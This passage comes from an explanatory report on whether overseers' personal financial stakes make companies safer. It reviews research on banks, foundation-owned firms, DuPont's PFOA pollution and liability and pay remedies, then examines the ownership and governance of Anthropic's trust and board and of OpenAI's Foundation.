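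Such managers may also overpay themselves or run the mutual inefficiently, though the evidence on efficiency is mixed. Balla and colleagues cite research by Mester that found inefficiencies at Californian mutuals in 1982, but found that by 1991 stock S&Ls were on average less efficient than mutuals. Mutuals also have trouble raising capital after a loss, because they have traditionally had to rely on their own profits for it.

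Some mutuals have sold a minority of their stock to outsiders through a holding company while depositors kept control. Only one of the 67 thrifts of this kind in the study failed, even though they did more construction lending than other mutuals. They could pay managers in stock, so a limited stake may be compatible with safety when shareholders don't control the institution. This is weak evidence, because the sample is small and includes only one failure.

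### Banks with political boards

Spain's savings banks, the *cajas*, had no shareholders, but many lent heavily to property developers before the crash. Their boards included local politicians, founders, depositors and employees, and had a formal duty to maximise long-term returns for the caja's charitable foundation. *Did Good Cajas Extend Bad Loans?* (Cuñat and Garicano, 2010) gives figures for 30 cajas, where real estate loans made up between 13% and 44% of lending in 2007. By July 2009, the share of loans in trouble ranged from under 2% to over 7%, except at one caja that the Bank of Spain had taken over, which reported 17%.

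Chairmen played a large part in running the cajas, so Cuñat and Garicano collected information on each chairman's education and career. The share of troubled loans was about one percentage point higher where the chairman had no postgraduate education, and another point higher where he had never worked in banking. It was about 0.8 points higher where he had held elected office. These differences are large, since troubled loans averaged only 4–5%. The rules for appointing the board and the strength of political parties on it showed no clear relation to troubled loans.

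Incompetence fits the cajas' poor results better than a reasonable bet that failed, which is how Fahlenbrach and Stulz explained US banks' results in the crisis. The features of caja chairmen that went with more bad loans also went with lower profits before the crisis. However, a third factor may explain both the weak chairmen and the poor results. For example, a badly run caja might have been unable to attract a good chairman. And since Cuñat and Garicano compared cajas only with one another, their results don't show whether shareholders would have prevented the losses.

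In *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, Hau and Thum (2009) compared German banks with different owners. They examined the careers of 593 supervisory board members at the 29 largest German banks, about half of which were state-owned. Supervisory boards oversee German companies but don't manage them. Hau and Thum gave each member a point for every "yes" to 14 questions about education, finance and management, such as whether the person had ever worked in banking (VoxEU, *Board incompetence and subprime crisis*).

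Bank losses were larger where boards knew less about finance. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, reports that board members at private banks scored about three times as high on finance as board members at state banks. The state banks, whose boards included many political appointees with no financial background, lost about three times as much on average.

Members of a state bank's board normally have none of their own money in it, but this may not explain the losses, because the state banks also had different owners and less expert boards. A sample of 29 banks is too small to separate these differences reliably. Hau, Radach and Thum (2024), in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, found that German bank boards had become only slightly more competent since the crisis, and that public banks still lagged behind.

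### Independent directors and capital

Independent directors of listed banks may own stock and often receive it as pay, so studies of independence don't test what happens when directors lose their stake. They do show how a board can make a bank safer while leaving its shareholders worse off.

Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012), in *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis*, studied 296 financial companies in 30 countries and found that those with more independent boards had worse share returns during the crisis. Erkens and colleagues think this happened because these companies raised more capital by selling new shares, which transferred wealth from existing shareholders to lenders.

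Suppose a bank owes $90 million and its assets will be worth either $110 million or $70 million, with equal odds. On average, its shareholders get $10 million and its lenders $80 million. The board now sells $10 million of new shares and keeps the cash, so the bank will have either $120 million or $80 million. The shares are now worth $15 million in total, on average, but the new investors will pay $10 million only for shares worth that much. The original shareholders are left with $5 million, half of what they had, while the lenders' average repayment rises to $85 million.

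A researcher who judged this board by share returns would rate it poorly, even though it cut the shortfall after a bad result from $20 million to $10 million. A director whose savings were in the original shares would have a reason to resist the sale, because she would bear part of its cost, and a director with no stock would not have that reason. The absence of a stake could make a bank safer in this way, but Erkens and colleagues' explanation concerns independent directors, not directors without stock. Banks with independent boards may also have sold more shares because they were in deeper trouble or because regulators pressed them to.

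Board independence may also affect the risks a bank takes before a crisis. In a 2010 draft, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking and Performance?*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson found that US financial institutions with a larger share of independent directors had lower market-based measures of risk.

### When expertise goes with more risk

Minton and colleagues (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis. These banks performed slightly better before the crisis and much worse during it. The Spanish and German results, by contrast, suggest that a bank should want financial experts on its board.

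Minton and colleagues conclude that the experts supported risks that looked good for shareholders at the time. They report that the result is not explained by a powerful chief executive choosing experts who would approve whatever he wanted.

One way to reconcile the findings is that a board needs some expertise to recognise a danger, while further expertise helps it pursue whatever goal it already has. A board member who has never worked in finance may approve a portfolio of mortgage securities without understanding how it could fail, while an expert may understand the danger and accept it because the expected return is high enough for shareholders. None of these studies tests this explanation directly. If it is right, adding experts to a board will make a bank safer only when they also have a reason to care about safety.

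### Companies that belong to foundations

Banks are unusual because governments insure their deposits. Many ordinary companies in northern Europe, especially Denmark, have a charitable foundation as their main owner. A foundation controls Carlsberg, for example. Economists call these owners industrial or enterprise foundations. They have no shareholders, and their boards usually choose their own successors. Thomsen and Kavadis, in *Enterprise Foundations*, list the lack of a personal profit motive among the distinctive features of these foundations.

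Herrmann and Franke (2002) and several studies by Steen Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies performed about as well as others on average, or slightly better, on measures such as profitability, growth and share returns. These findings do not support standard agency theory's prediction that such companies will waste money because nobody outside the foundation can replace its board.

Foundation-owned companies are also more cautious. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) found that they borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer. Less borrowing makes a company safer, but the lower turnover of managers is harder to interpret. It may reflect patience, but it could also mean that boards tolerate poor managers, since at other companies directors with large shareholdings were quicker to dismiss a failing chief executive.

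The survival figures also need caution. In Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever*, Thomsen says that industrial foundations live five times longer than other types of companies. But founders who create a foundation usually have a successful company to put in it, so part of the difference probably arises because successful companies are more likely to become foundation-owned. One research group has produced much of this work, and in 2020 the Carlsberg Foundation gave Thomsen about DKK 1 million to study industrial foundations like itself. The grant came after the 2018 study, so it is not evidence of bias in that study, but independent replication would be useful.

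A foundation can depend on the value of the company it oversees even when its board members don't. Invest in Denmark's *Industrial Foundations* explains that Danish foundations pay for research and other charitable work out of their companies' profits. Suppose a foundation receives $100 million a year in dividends from one company and spends it all on medical research. If a safety problem delays a product and halves the dividend, the foundation must cut its grants by $50 million. No board member loses money, but people who joined the board to fund medical research may care more about those grants than a wealthy director cares about her shares. The OpenAI Foundation, which holds stock in the company it oversees, may face the same conflict between safety and funding its grants.

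Such a foundation has good reason to avoid debts that could bankrupt the company, but much less reason to avoid harm to outsiders when the company won't have to pay for it.

### What changed along with the stake

In each of these comparisons, something other than the overseers' stake also differed, and in the Spanish case nobody had a stake at all.

| Comparison | Difference in stakes | Other differences |
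|---|---|---|
| Stock thrifts and mutuals | Managers and directors could own stock only in stock thrifts | Outside shareholders, threat of takeover, access to new capital |
| Spanish cajas with one another | None | Chairman's education, banking experience and political past |
| German private and state banks | Members of state banks' boards normally had none | Type of owner, political appointment, financial expertise |
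| Listed banks with more and fewer independent directors | Unclear, since independent directors may own stock | Directors' ties to management |
| Foundation-owned companies and others | Foundation board members have no personal profit motive | A permanent owner whose board chooses its own successors |

The thrifts come closest to isolating the effect of ownership, and those without shareholders were safer. The cajas show that this isn't always the case. When nobody has a stake, whoever appoints the overseers may have more influence over their goals. Cuñat and Garicano describe research by García-Cestona and Surroca (2007), who found that cajas controlled by depositors and employees focused on profit and access to financial services, and performed better, while those controlled by public authorities focused mainly on regional development. Illueca, Norden and Udell (2008) found that cajas with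 boards dominated by local authorities were more likely to expand into regions where the same political party was in power.

Overseers also need information and the power to act on it. A bank's risk managers can provide some of both, because they track its exposures and may be able to stop a trade or a loan. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how strong and independent the risk managers were at US bank holding companies. Banks that scored higher before the crisis had lower tail risk (exposure to rare, very large losses), fewer bad loans, and better profits and share returns during the crisis. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also followed by lower tail risk and higher profits.

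A bank that already wants to be careful is more likely to hire a strong risk manager and listen to her, so giving a risk manager at a reckless bank the same powers might achieve less. But a risk manager who can refuse a loan may stop it whether or not she owns shares.

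## Harm to people outside the company and ways to charge it to overseers

Most research on director and executive stock ownership measures what shareholders, lenders or deposit insurers gained or lost. Few researchers have measured harm to anyone else, and even fewer have linked it to that ownership.

### Product recalls and workplace injuries

Customers hurt by a faulty product can often sue, so the company bears part of the cost. Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing caution to the wind*, argued that stock options nevertheless make chief executives less careful about product safety. They studied companies in two industries closely regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration and measured options as a share of the chief executive's pay, averaged over two years, according to a New York Times report quoted by Public Citizen, a consumer group. Companies that paid more in options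 were more likely to recall a product and had more recalls.

The effect may be large. Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016), a blog post, quotes an estimate that raising options from 25% to 75% of pay makes a recall 35% more likely. If the increase is proportional, a company with a 10% chance of a recall would then have a 13.5% chance.

A summary by North Carolina State University adds that the relation was weaker for founders and longer-serving chief executives. Founders may care more about the company's reputation, or own so many shares that the options matter less to them.

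Companies chose how to pay these chief executives, so a third factor may explain the pattern. For example, a company that launches many new products might prefer to pay in options and also have more recalls. Recalls, like restatements of accounts, are an ambiguous measure, because a careful company may recall a product that a careless one would keep selling. Wowak and colleagues also did not examine restricted stock, whose holders lose money when a safety problem lowers the share price.

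The evidence on workplace injuries is less direct. Akey and Appel cite Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), who show that a company's financial distress affects its workers' safety. This suggests that companies short of money may save it in ways that make their workers less safe, but it does not show whether executives with more stock run more dangerous workplaces.

### Limited liability and toxic emissions

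The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can charge the cost of cleaning up a toxic site to the companies responsible. Cleanups cost $43 million on average. If a subsidiary can't pay, its parent company might be able to. Until 1998, courts in some parts of the country made parents pay if they controlled the subsidiary or could have. That year, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting plant itself.

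Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this ruling as a natural experiment. They compared subsidiaries' plants in areas where the ruling reduced parents' liability with those in areas where the courts had already taken the narrower view. Over the next five years, toxic ground pollution at plants in the first group rose 5–9% relative to the second. In the same areas, plants with no parent company did not pollute more, which makes a local economic boom an unlikely explanation.

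The plants did not produce noticeably more. They made fewer pollution-reducing improvements to their production processes, and the increase in pollution was concentrated at subsidiaries that were slow to pay their bills. This is what we would expect if parent companies had been paying for pollution control partly to avoid a cleanup bill that a weak subsidiary couldn't cover.

Akey and Appel also divided the listed parents by their top executives' vega. Pollution rose significantly only where vega was above the median. They found no such difference when they divided the parents by delta. This is the closest any of these studies comes to linking executives' stakes with harm to outsiders, but Akey and Appel urge caution because the affected and unaffected plants within these smaller groups differed in other ways. Their main result, which concerns liability, is stronger. Plants polluted more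 when their owners were less likely to pay for pollution.

### DuPont's decision to keep polluting

*Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) examines one decision in much more detail. The chemical company DuPont used PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. By 1984 its own scientists knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood, and the company had just found it in local tap water. DuPont's executives met that May to consider three options: stop using PFOA, keep using it but install an incinerator to reduce emissions, or keep using it without one. They chose the third and later more than doubled production.

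Shapira and Zingales used internal documents that came out in later lawsuits to estimate what each choice was worth in 1984.

| Item | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profit from continuing to use PFOA | About $1.1 billion |
| Cost of the incinerator | $18.8 million |
| Harm to local people's health | $369 million |
| Legal penalties that DuPont eventually paid | About $100 million |

The estimate of health costs is deliberately low. It covers 70,000 people who lived near the plant and six diseases that an independent panel of scientists later linked to PFOA, and it leaves out damage to the environment. Even by this estimate, the incinerator would have cost about a twentieth as much as the harm.

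For shareholders, the comparison is between the incinerator and the expected penalty. DuPont eventually paid more than $1 billion, but mostly in 2005 and 2017. At the 9.8% interest rate that Shapira and Zingales use, a dollar paid in 2017 was worth less than five cents in 1984. If the company avoided the whole penalty by installing the incinerator, the investment would pay for itself only if the chance of being caught was above 18.8/100, or about 19%. (The $18.8 million appears to assume that the incinerator runs for ever. If it ran only until DuPont stopped using PFOA in 2013, it would cost about $15 million and the break-even chance would be about 15%.)

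Shapira and Zingales think that the executives would have put their chance of being caught below 19%. They point to four unlikely events that led to the largest payments:

- The farmers who first sued found, through a family connection, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and knew how to read their files.
- DuPont's managers and lawyers wrote unguarded emails, not realising that opponents could obtain them.
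- West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to a toxin to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill.
- The lawyers spent settlement money on a health study of about 65,000 people, which made it possible to link PFOA to specific diseases.

If each event had a 50% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four was about 6%. But this is only the chance of the route the case took, and DuPont might have been caught in some other way. Evidence from other companies is more persuasive. When the EPA offered a limited amnesty in 1991, chemical companies sent in 11,000 reports of risks, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years. Evidently companies had withheld a lot of information about risks without being caught.

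DuPont's leaders had reason to care about the share price. Its executives held about 1.5 million options in 1984, most directors benefited from a plan tied to earnings, and many of the outside directors were former executives or represented large shareholders. But a director with 0.01% of the company would have saved less than $2,000 by rejecting the incinerator. Her stake would have given her only a weak incentive to pollute, but no reason to spend the company's money on protecting the neighbours. We also can't tell what a board without stock would have done, and Shapira and Zingales found no clear evidence that the executives consciously decided to harm people.

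DuPont's case shows that the most profitable decision for shareholders can be terrible for the public, even when the company is solvent, respected and eventually sued. A director who held stock for the long term would also have had the wrong incentive, because most of the penalty came 33 years later.

### Risks that diversified shareholders would reject

Investors who own a little of every company may suffer some of this harm themselves. In *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value*, Armour and Gordon use this point to argue that paying bank managers in stock can hurt the shareholders it is meant to help.

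Their example is a bank whose shares are worth $1 million. A manager owns half, and diversified shareholders own the other half along with $100 million of shares in other companies. The manager can choose a strategy with a 90% chance of gaining $333,000 for the bank's shareholders and a 10% chance of making their shares in the bank worthless. If the bank fails, all other shares fall by 10%.

| Average result of the risky strategy | Manager | Diversified shareholders |
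|---|---|---|
| On shares in the bank | Gain of $100,000 | Gain of $100,000 |
| On shares in other companies | None | Loss of $1 million |
| Total | Gain of $100,000 | Loss of $900,000 |

The bank's share price would not reveal this conflict. An investor who sells her shares gives up the $100,000 gain and still faces the $1 million loss on everything else. She is therefore better off holding the shares, and their price rises when the bank adopts the strategy, even though it hurts the bank's shareholders.

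The argument depends on how far one bank's failure lowers the value of other companies. In the example, diversified shareholders would reject the strategy if that value fell by more than 1%. A very large bank might have that effect, but few of the small banks that failed after 2008 could have done so alone.

It also requires the manager to have little invested outside the bank. If she had more than $10 million in other companies, 20 times her stake in the bank, she would also lose on average and would reject the strategy. Fear of ruin could also make her reject it, but with logarithmic utility she would do so only if she had less than about $52,000 of other wealth. Armour and Gordon acknowledge that managers may be risk-averse, but reply that risk aversion only raises the profit needed to tempt them.

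Diversified shareholders often hold most of a large bank's shares, so they could in principle restrain it. But most of them invest through funds, and clients compare each fund with its rivals. A fund that spends money restraining a bank helps every rival that owns the same shares. The investors most willing to challenge managers usually have a large holding in one company and want its share price to rise. Enriques and Romano (2022) reject the assumption that all shareholders want each company to maximise its own value, but shareholders with other goals still need a way to make companies pursue them.

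Armour and Gordon cite Laeven and Levine, who found more risk at banks with large owners, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz, who found worse results at banks whose chief executives had strong financial incentives. Both findings are consistent with Armour and Gordon's theory, but also with risk shifting or with a reasonable bet that failed. Neither study measured what diversified shareholders lost on their other investments.

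Armour and Gordon think the case is weaker outside finance. An oil company that causes a spill must compensate many of the people it harms, and governments tend to demand more money from it, whereas they may rescue a failing bank. BP recorded charges of $42.7 billion for the Deepwater Horizon disaster. But victims often can't recover purely financial losses in court, and Armour and Gordon mention defective software as a non-financial product that might cause such losses.

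Even where the argument works, it protects the public only from harm that lowers share prices across the market. DuPont poisoned the water of 70,000 people, but this would hardly have affected the returns of an investor who owned the whole stock market.

### Pay that is lost if the company fails

Inside debt (pensions and deferred pay that the company owes a manager) exposes her to the same kind of loss as the company's lenders. Take the manager in the first invented company, who owned 1% of the shares, had $1 million in outside savings and chose the risky plan. Suppose the $1 million is instead a pension that ranks equally with the company's other debts. After a bad result, the company has $70 million to pay debts of $90 million, so she gets only $778,000 of her pension. The risky plan is now worth about $1.01 million to her, compared with $1.1 million for the safe plan, so she chooses the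 safe plan.

Inside debt, such as the pension a bank owes its chief executive, seems to have mattered in the 2008 crisis, since stock and option incentives no longer predicted banks' results once Tung and Wang accounted for it. But a cautious bank may be more likely to offer a generous pension and to keep its chief executive long enough to build one up, so its caution may explain some of the link between inside debt and results.

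Inside debt makes a manager lose money if the company fails, but it gives her the same incentive to avoid a failure that harms nobody else as one that does $5 billion of damage. It also wouldn't have helped in West Virginia in 1984, because polluting the water didn't threaten DuPont's ability to pay pensions.

Another problem with tying pay to the market price of the company's bonds is that it would reward or punish executives mainly for things they don't control. Armour and Gordon point out that bond prices usually respond more to interest rates than to the company's own risk of default.

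### Deferral, clawback and the European bonus cap

Under deferral, the company pays a bonus later and can cancel it if the results turn out badly. A clawback lets the company recover pay the executive has already received. Deferral is easier to enforce because the company still has the money, while a clawback may require suing an executive who has spent it.

After the crisis, the G20 group of large economies endorsed principles under which banks should defer 40–60% of senior executives' variable pay for at least three years. Armour and Gordon support the general idea but doubt that there is any special justification for these numbers.

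A rough calculation shows that the length of time a bank holds back pay can change an executive's choice. The invented bank executive in the discussion of the crisis took out $120 million over eight years before her bank collapsed, but would have earned a total of $90 million if she had been careful. Suppose she received the $120 million evenly, at $15 million a year, and the rule covered all of it. If the bank held back 60% for three years, she would forfeit $27 million in the collapse and keep $93 million, so the risky strategy would still pay slightly better. If it held back 60% for four years, she would keep only $84 million and would prefer to be careful.

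The European Union went further and capped bankers' variable pay relative to their fixed pay. The cap reduces the reward for a good year, but it may also reduce the penalty for a bad one, because more of their pay is fixed. Armour and Gordon cite a prediction by Murphy (2013) that the cap would increase the incentive to take risks. They also cite press reports that banks avoided the cap by paying "allowances" that counted as fixed pay but varied. Neither the prediction nor the reports show whether the banks took more or less risk.

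When Armour and Gordon wrote in 2014, lobbying and disagreements between agencies had prevented any effective deferral rules for banks in the United States. Since 2023, US stock exchanges have required listed companies to recover executives' incentive pay that was based on misstated accounts. That rule would not apply to an executive whose factory poisoned people nearby if the company's accounts were accurate.

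A pay deferral that is long enough for a bank may be far too short for other kinds of harm. DuPont's executives would have received their deferred pay by 1987, 30 years before the company made its largest payment.

### Making owners and directors pay more than they invested

Another approach is to make owners liable for more than the value of their shares. Until the 1930s many US bank shareholders faced double liability. If the bank failed, they could lose their investment and also have to pay up to the face value of their shares.

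In the first invented company, shareholders with $10 million at stake preferred the risky plan because it gave them either $30 million or nothing, an average of $15 million. If they also owed $10 million after a bad result, their average would fall to $10 million, the same as under the safe plan, and they would no longer have a financial reason to prefer the risky plan.

Historical evidence broadly supports the theory. Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, found that US state banks took less risk where their shareholders faced double liability. But states chose their own liability rules and may have differed in other ways that affected banks.

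*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compares bankers who married before and after New England states passed laws in the 19th century protecting a wife's property from her husband's creditors. Those who married afterward had less family wealth at risk. Their banks borrowed more relative to their capital and lost more in the depression of the 1870s, especially where the wife was rich relative to her husband. Unlike most differences in stakes, this one came mainly from the date of a wedding, so it is good evidence that personal liability makes bankers more careful. But the liability gave them reason to fear only the losses of the bank and its creditors.

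Armour and Gordon would make the directors and officers of very large banks personally liable for negligence that contributes to serious losses. US courts once protected depositors by holding bank directors to a stricter standard than other directors, but this protection faded after the government began to insure deposits. Today the business judgment rule protects a director who makes an informed decision in good faith, even if the decision turns out badly.

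The usual defence of that rule is that directors gain little from a successful risk but could owe the entire loss from a failed one. Even a small chance of being held liable might therefore make them reject almost any risk. Armour and Gordon accept this defence for ordinary companies, but they argue that diversified shareholders want more caution from a bank whose failure would damage the whole economy. They would let shareholders sue on the bank's behalf before it fails, so that the threat of liability doesn't depend on a bankruptcy that the government may prevent. They admit that they are much surer of the problem than of this solution.

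Their proposal would measure damages by the bank's losses, which could be much smaller than the harm to everyone else. Shapira and Zingales also warn that heavier penalties may encourage companies to conceal harm. They recommend changes that would reveal harm sooner, such as letting employees sue polluters on the government's behalf and share in the proceeds. They would also redesign the interest that courts add to damages, so that companies gain less from delay. Even if DuPont had been certain to be caught, a payment in 2017 would have had to be about $8 billion to weigh as heavily in 1984 as the $369 million of health costs.

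### The limit of a person's wealth

Each of these remedies can take away only what someone has. A manager can lose her shares, her deferred pay and, if she is personally liable, her savings and her house. Once the harm exceeds the total value of these, further harm does not increase what she can lose.

This matters most for unlikely disasters. In the earlier example, where a company's project had a 1% chance of doing $5 billion of damage, a manager with 1% of the shares gained $89,000 on average by going ahead. If she cared only about averages, a penalty of $8.9 million on top of her lost shares would be enough to deter her. If the chance of disaster were 0.1%, the penalty would have to be about $99 million. Both penalties far exceed her other wealth, which was $50,000.

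The owners together have more money, but they may not have enough either. Double liability would add at most $100 million to what the owners of that company could lose, and they would go ahead unless they owed at least $890 million. Large companies can run out of money too. Akey and Appel describe cleanup claims of $4.8 billion against Lyondell, $3.6 billion against Asarco and $2.1 billion against Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the government recovered only a fraction of its claims.

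Overseers also have no financial reason to fear a penalty, however large, if they expect that nobody will be able to collect it. By the time the public learned about PFOA, the people who had made the decisions in the 1980s had died, retired or escaped mention in the press. In an extreme case, a disaster could kill the people who would have sued or leave no court able to hear their case.

Rules that prevent harm don't depend on collecting money afterwards. If regulators had required DuPont to install the incinerator in 1984, it would have cost the company $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. But regulators would have needed to know about the danger first, and DuPont had not told them that PFOA was in the water.

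## Who holds stock among the overseers of OpenAI and Anthropic

The implications of these findings for AI companies depend on who oversees the companies and what those people own. Anthropic and OpenAI each place a body with a public purpose above the company's board. Anthropic's is a trust whose members own no stock in the company, while OpenAI's is a charitable foundation that owns a large amount of OpenAI stock. Anthropic has disclosed much more than OpenAI about its directors and executives because it had to publish a prospectus to sell shares to the public in November 2026.

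### Anthropic's listing and its five kinds of share

Anthropic filed the prospectus with the SEC on October 26 and amended it on November 2. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives the offering price as $83 a share. That price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting shares it may still have to issue, for example to employees with options.

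An ordinary share carries both a vote and a claim on profits. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes how Anthropic divides these among five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| F | The seven founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% of general votes | None |
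| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | None |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Almost none | Yes |

Someone can therefore have great power over Anthropic through a share that pays nothing, and whether they also have a financial stake in the company depends on what else they own.

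### The trustees

Anthropic describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust as "an independent body of five financially disinterested members". The trust had four members after the physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October 2026. UA.News' *Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* lists the others as the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.

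None of Anthropic's trustees holds equity in the company, and Quartz reports that they are paid only for their time and service. The amount is unconfirmed. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, so a trustee doesn't need shareholders' support to stay.

An Anthropic trustee could soon own a little of the company through an index fund, without choosing to. Anthropic may become eligible for the Nasdaq-100 index after its shares have traded for 15 days, and many people keep their savings in funds that track such indexes. The SEC's rules for auditors allow small holdings of this kind.

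The trust's main power is over the board. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), under the prospectus the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that it can't dismiss the chief executive either, but it can replace directors, and the board can dismiss him.

The trust also has a right to some information. Before the listing, Anthropic's charter required the company to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The pseudonymous writer loops suggests in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that this notice would give the trust time to act through its directors.

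### The directors

Anthropic's board has seven seats. Holders of Class A and Class F stock elect three directors, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei, who is president and chairs the board. The trust elects the other four, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

In practice, the trust has not always held a majority. In early October 2026, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan held three of the trust's four board seats, and the fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left the board evenly divided between directors chosen by the trust and directors chosen by shareholders, and under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties.

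The trust may not be able to fill the fourth seat alone. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust nominates this director, but appointing or removing them requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. The Substack newsletter thezvi also calls one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the others. If the report is right, the trust can choose three directors freely but needs the founders' cooperation to choose a majority of the board.

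Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company because the trust can elect most of the board. This status exempts Anthropic from having a nominating committee made up only of independent directors. According to a Reuters report on the filing, carried by KSL, Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder, on that committee, where she will help decide who joins the board.

The directors whom the trust elects may themselves have a financial interest in the company. The pay policy, as reported from the October prospectus, gives outside directors $100,000 in cash and $325,000 in stock each year, so more than three-quarters of their pay is in stock. At the offering price, a year's grant is about 3,900 shares, or roughly 0.00003% of the company. A 1% rise in the share price would add $3,250 to the grant's value.

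A year's grant is at most about 0.03% of what Hastings, a billionaire, owns, but several years of grants could become a large part of a less wealthy director's savings. Directors may also own Anthropic stock from earlier grants or private investments, so their total stake may be larger than the annual grant.

Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee. If they receive the standard pay, both acquire more of the company's stock every year.

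### The founders

The seven founders have much larger stakes. Each had between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares on September 30, 2026, counting some options and stock units, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. Dario Amodei's figure includes some shares over which he may have only voting rights.

Each founder's holding changes in value by about $200 million when the share price moves by 1%. Together the founders hold about 1.7 billion shares, which is between 9% and 13% of the company depending on whether one counts shares not yet issued. They would therefore bear about a tenth of the loss from a decision that lowered the company's value, but they control just over half of the general votes. Issuing more Class A shares doesn't reduce that control. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the prospectus warns that the founders' interests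 may differ from those of other shareholders.

Each founder has one vote in deciding how to use the Class F share, regardless of how many ordinary shares they own. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders. A founder can lose this vote by leaving the company or by selling too many shares. Founders who want to keep their power over Anthropic must therefore also keep a financial stake in it.

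The founders have pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic equity to charity. If they did so at the offering price, each would keep about $4 billion of stock, and a 1% move in the share price would still change its value by $40 million. The pledge greatly reduces what a founder would personally gain from a higher share price, but the charities would also receive more, so a founder who cares about them may still want the price to rise.

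Anthropic has also committed 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, subject to shareholders' approval. According to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Commits 5% Stake To New Public Benefit Fund* (2026), the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% over a set baseline. Including pledges by founders and employees, about 20% of the company's shares are meant for public benefit. A rising valuation would make the fund's shares worth more and could also bring it additional shares.

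All seven of Anthropic's founders sold shares in the offering, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Anthropic идет на биржу* (2026), but they must hold their remaining shares for up to 365 days. Most other existing holders must hold theirs for up to 180 days, with some exceptions. A founder who learned of a serious problem soon after the listing would therefore have less opportunity to sell before investors found out.

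### Who can overrule the trust

Before the listing, Anthropic's charter gave other shareholders no way to override the trust. They could convert the trust's special share into ordinary stock only with its consent. But the separate agreement governing the trust was not public, and loops presumed that it let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

According to thezvi, the prospectus shows that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Employees' Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the stock they have pledged to charity, so an employee who has pledged nothing would have little or no say. How hard it would be to overrule the trust depends on the size of the majority required from employees, which is unconfirmed.

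The trustees therefore have no stake, but the people who could overrule them do. The pledges reduce the employees' personal interest in the share price, but someone who has pledged half her shares still owns the other half.

### OpenAI's directors and its Foundation

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, whose directors, like Anthropic's, must balance shareholders' interests with a public purpose. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them. The foundation received about 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

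The Foundation's stake was reportedly worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. If the company's value fell by 1%, the Foundation would have about $1.7 billion less for its charitable work. The directors own none of this money, but like the boards of other foundations that own companies, they may want to protect the Foundation's grants.

Less is known about what OpenAI's directors and executives own personally. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in the company, and the restructuring did not give him any. OpenAI also said before the restructuring that its independent directors held no equity. These statements do not show what anyone has received since. OpenAI Group began as a private company, so it did not have to publish directors' pay and executives' holdings as Anthropic did. Its directors' current pay and its other senior executives'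 stakes are unconfirmed.

As part of the restructuring, OpenAI agreed to specific safety terms with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk and can stop the release of a model. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board and attends the company's board meetings as an observer, not a director. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

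These terms restrict what the directors may consider but don't limit how much stock they may own. A director with a large shareholding would have a duty to ignore it when deciding whether a model was safe enough to release, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether she had.

### Other AI companies and the White House accord

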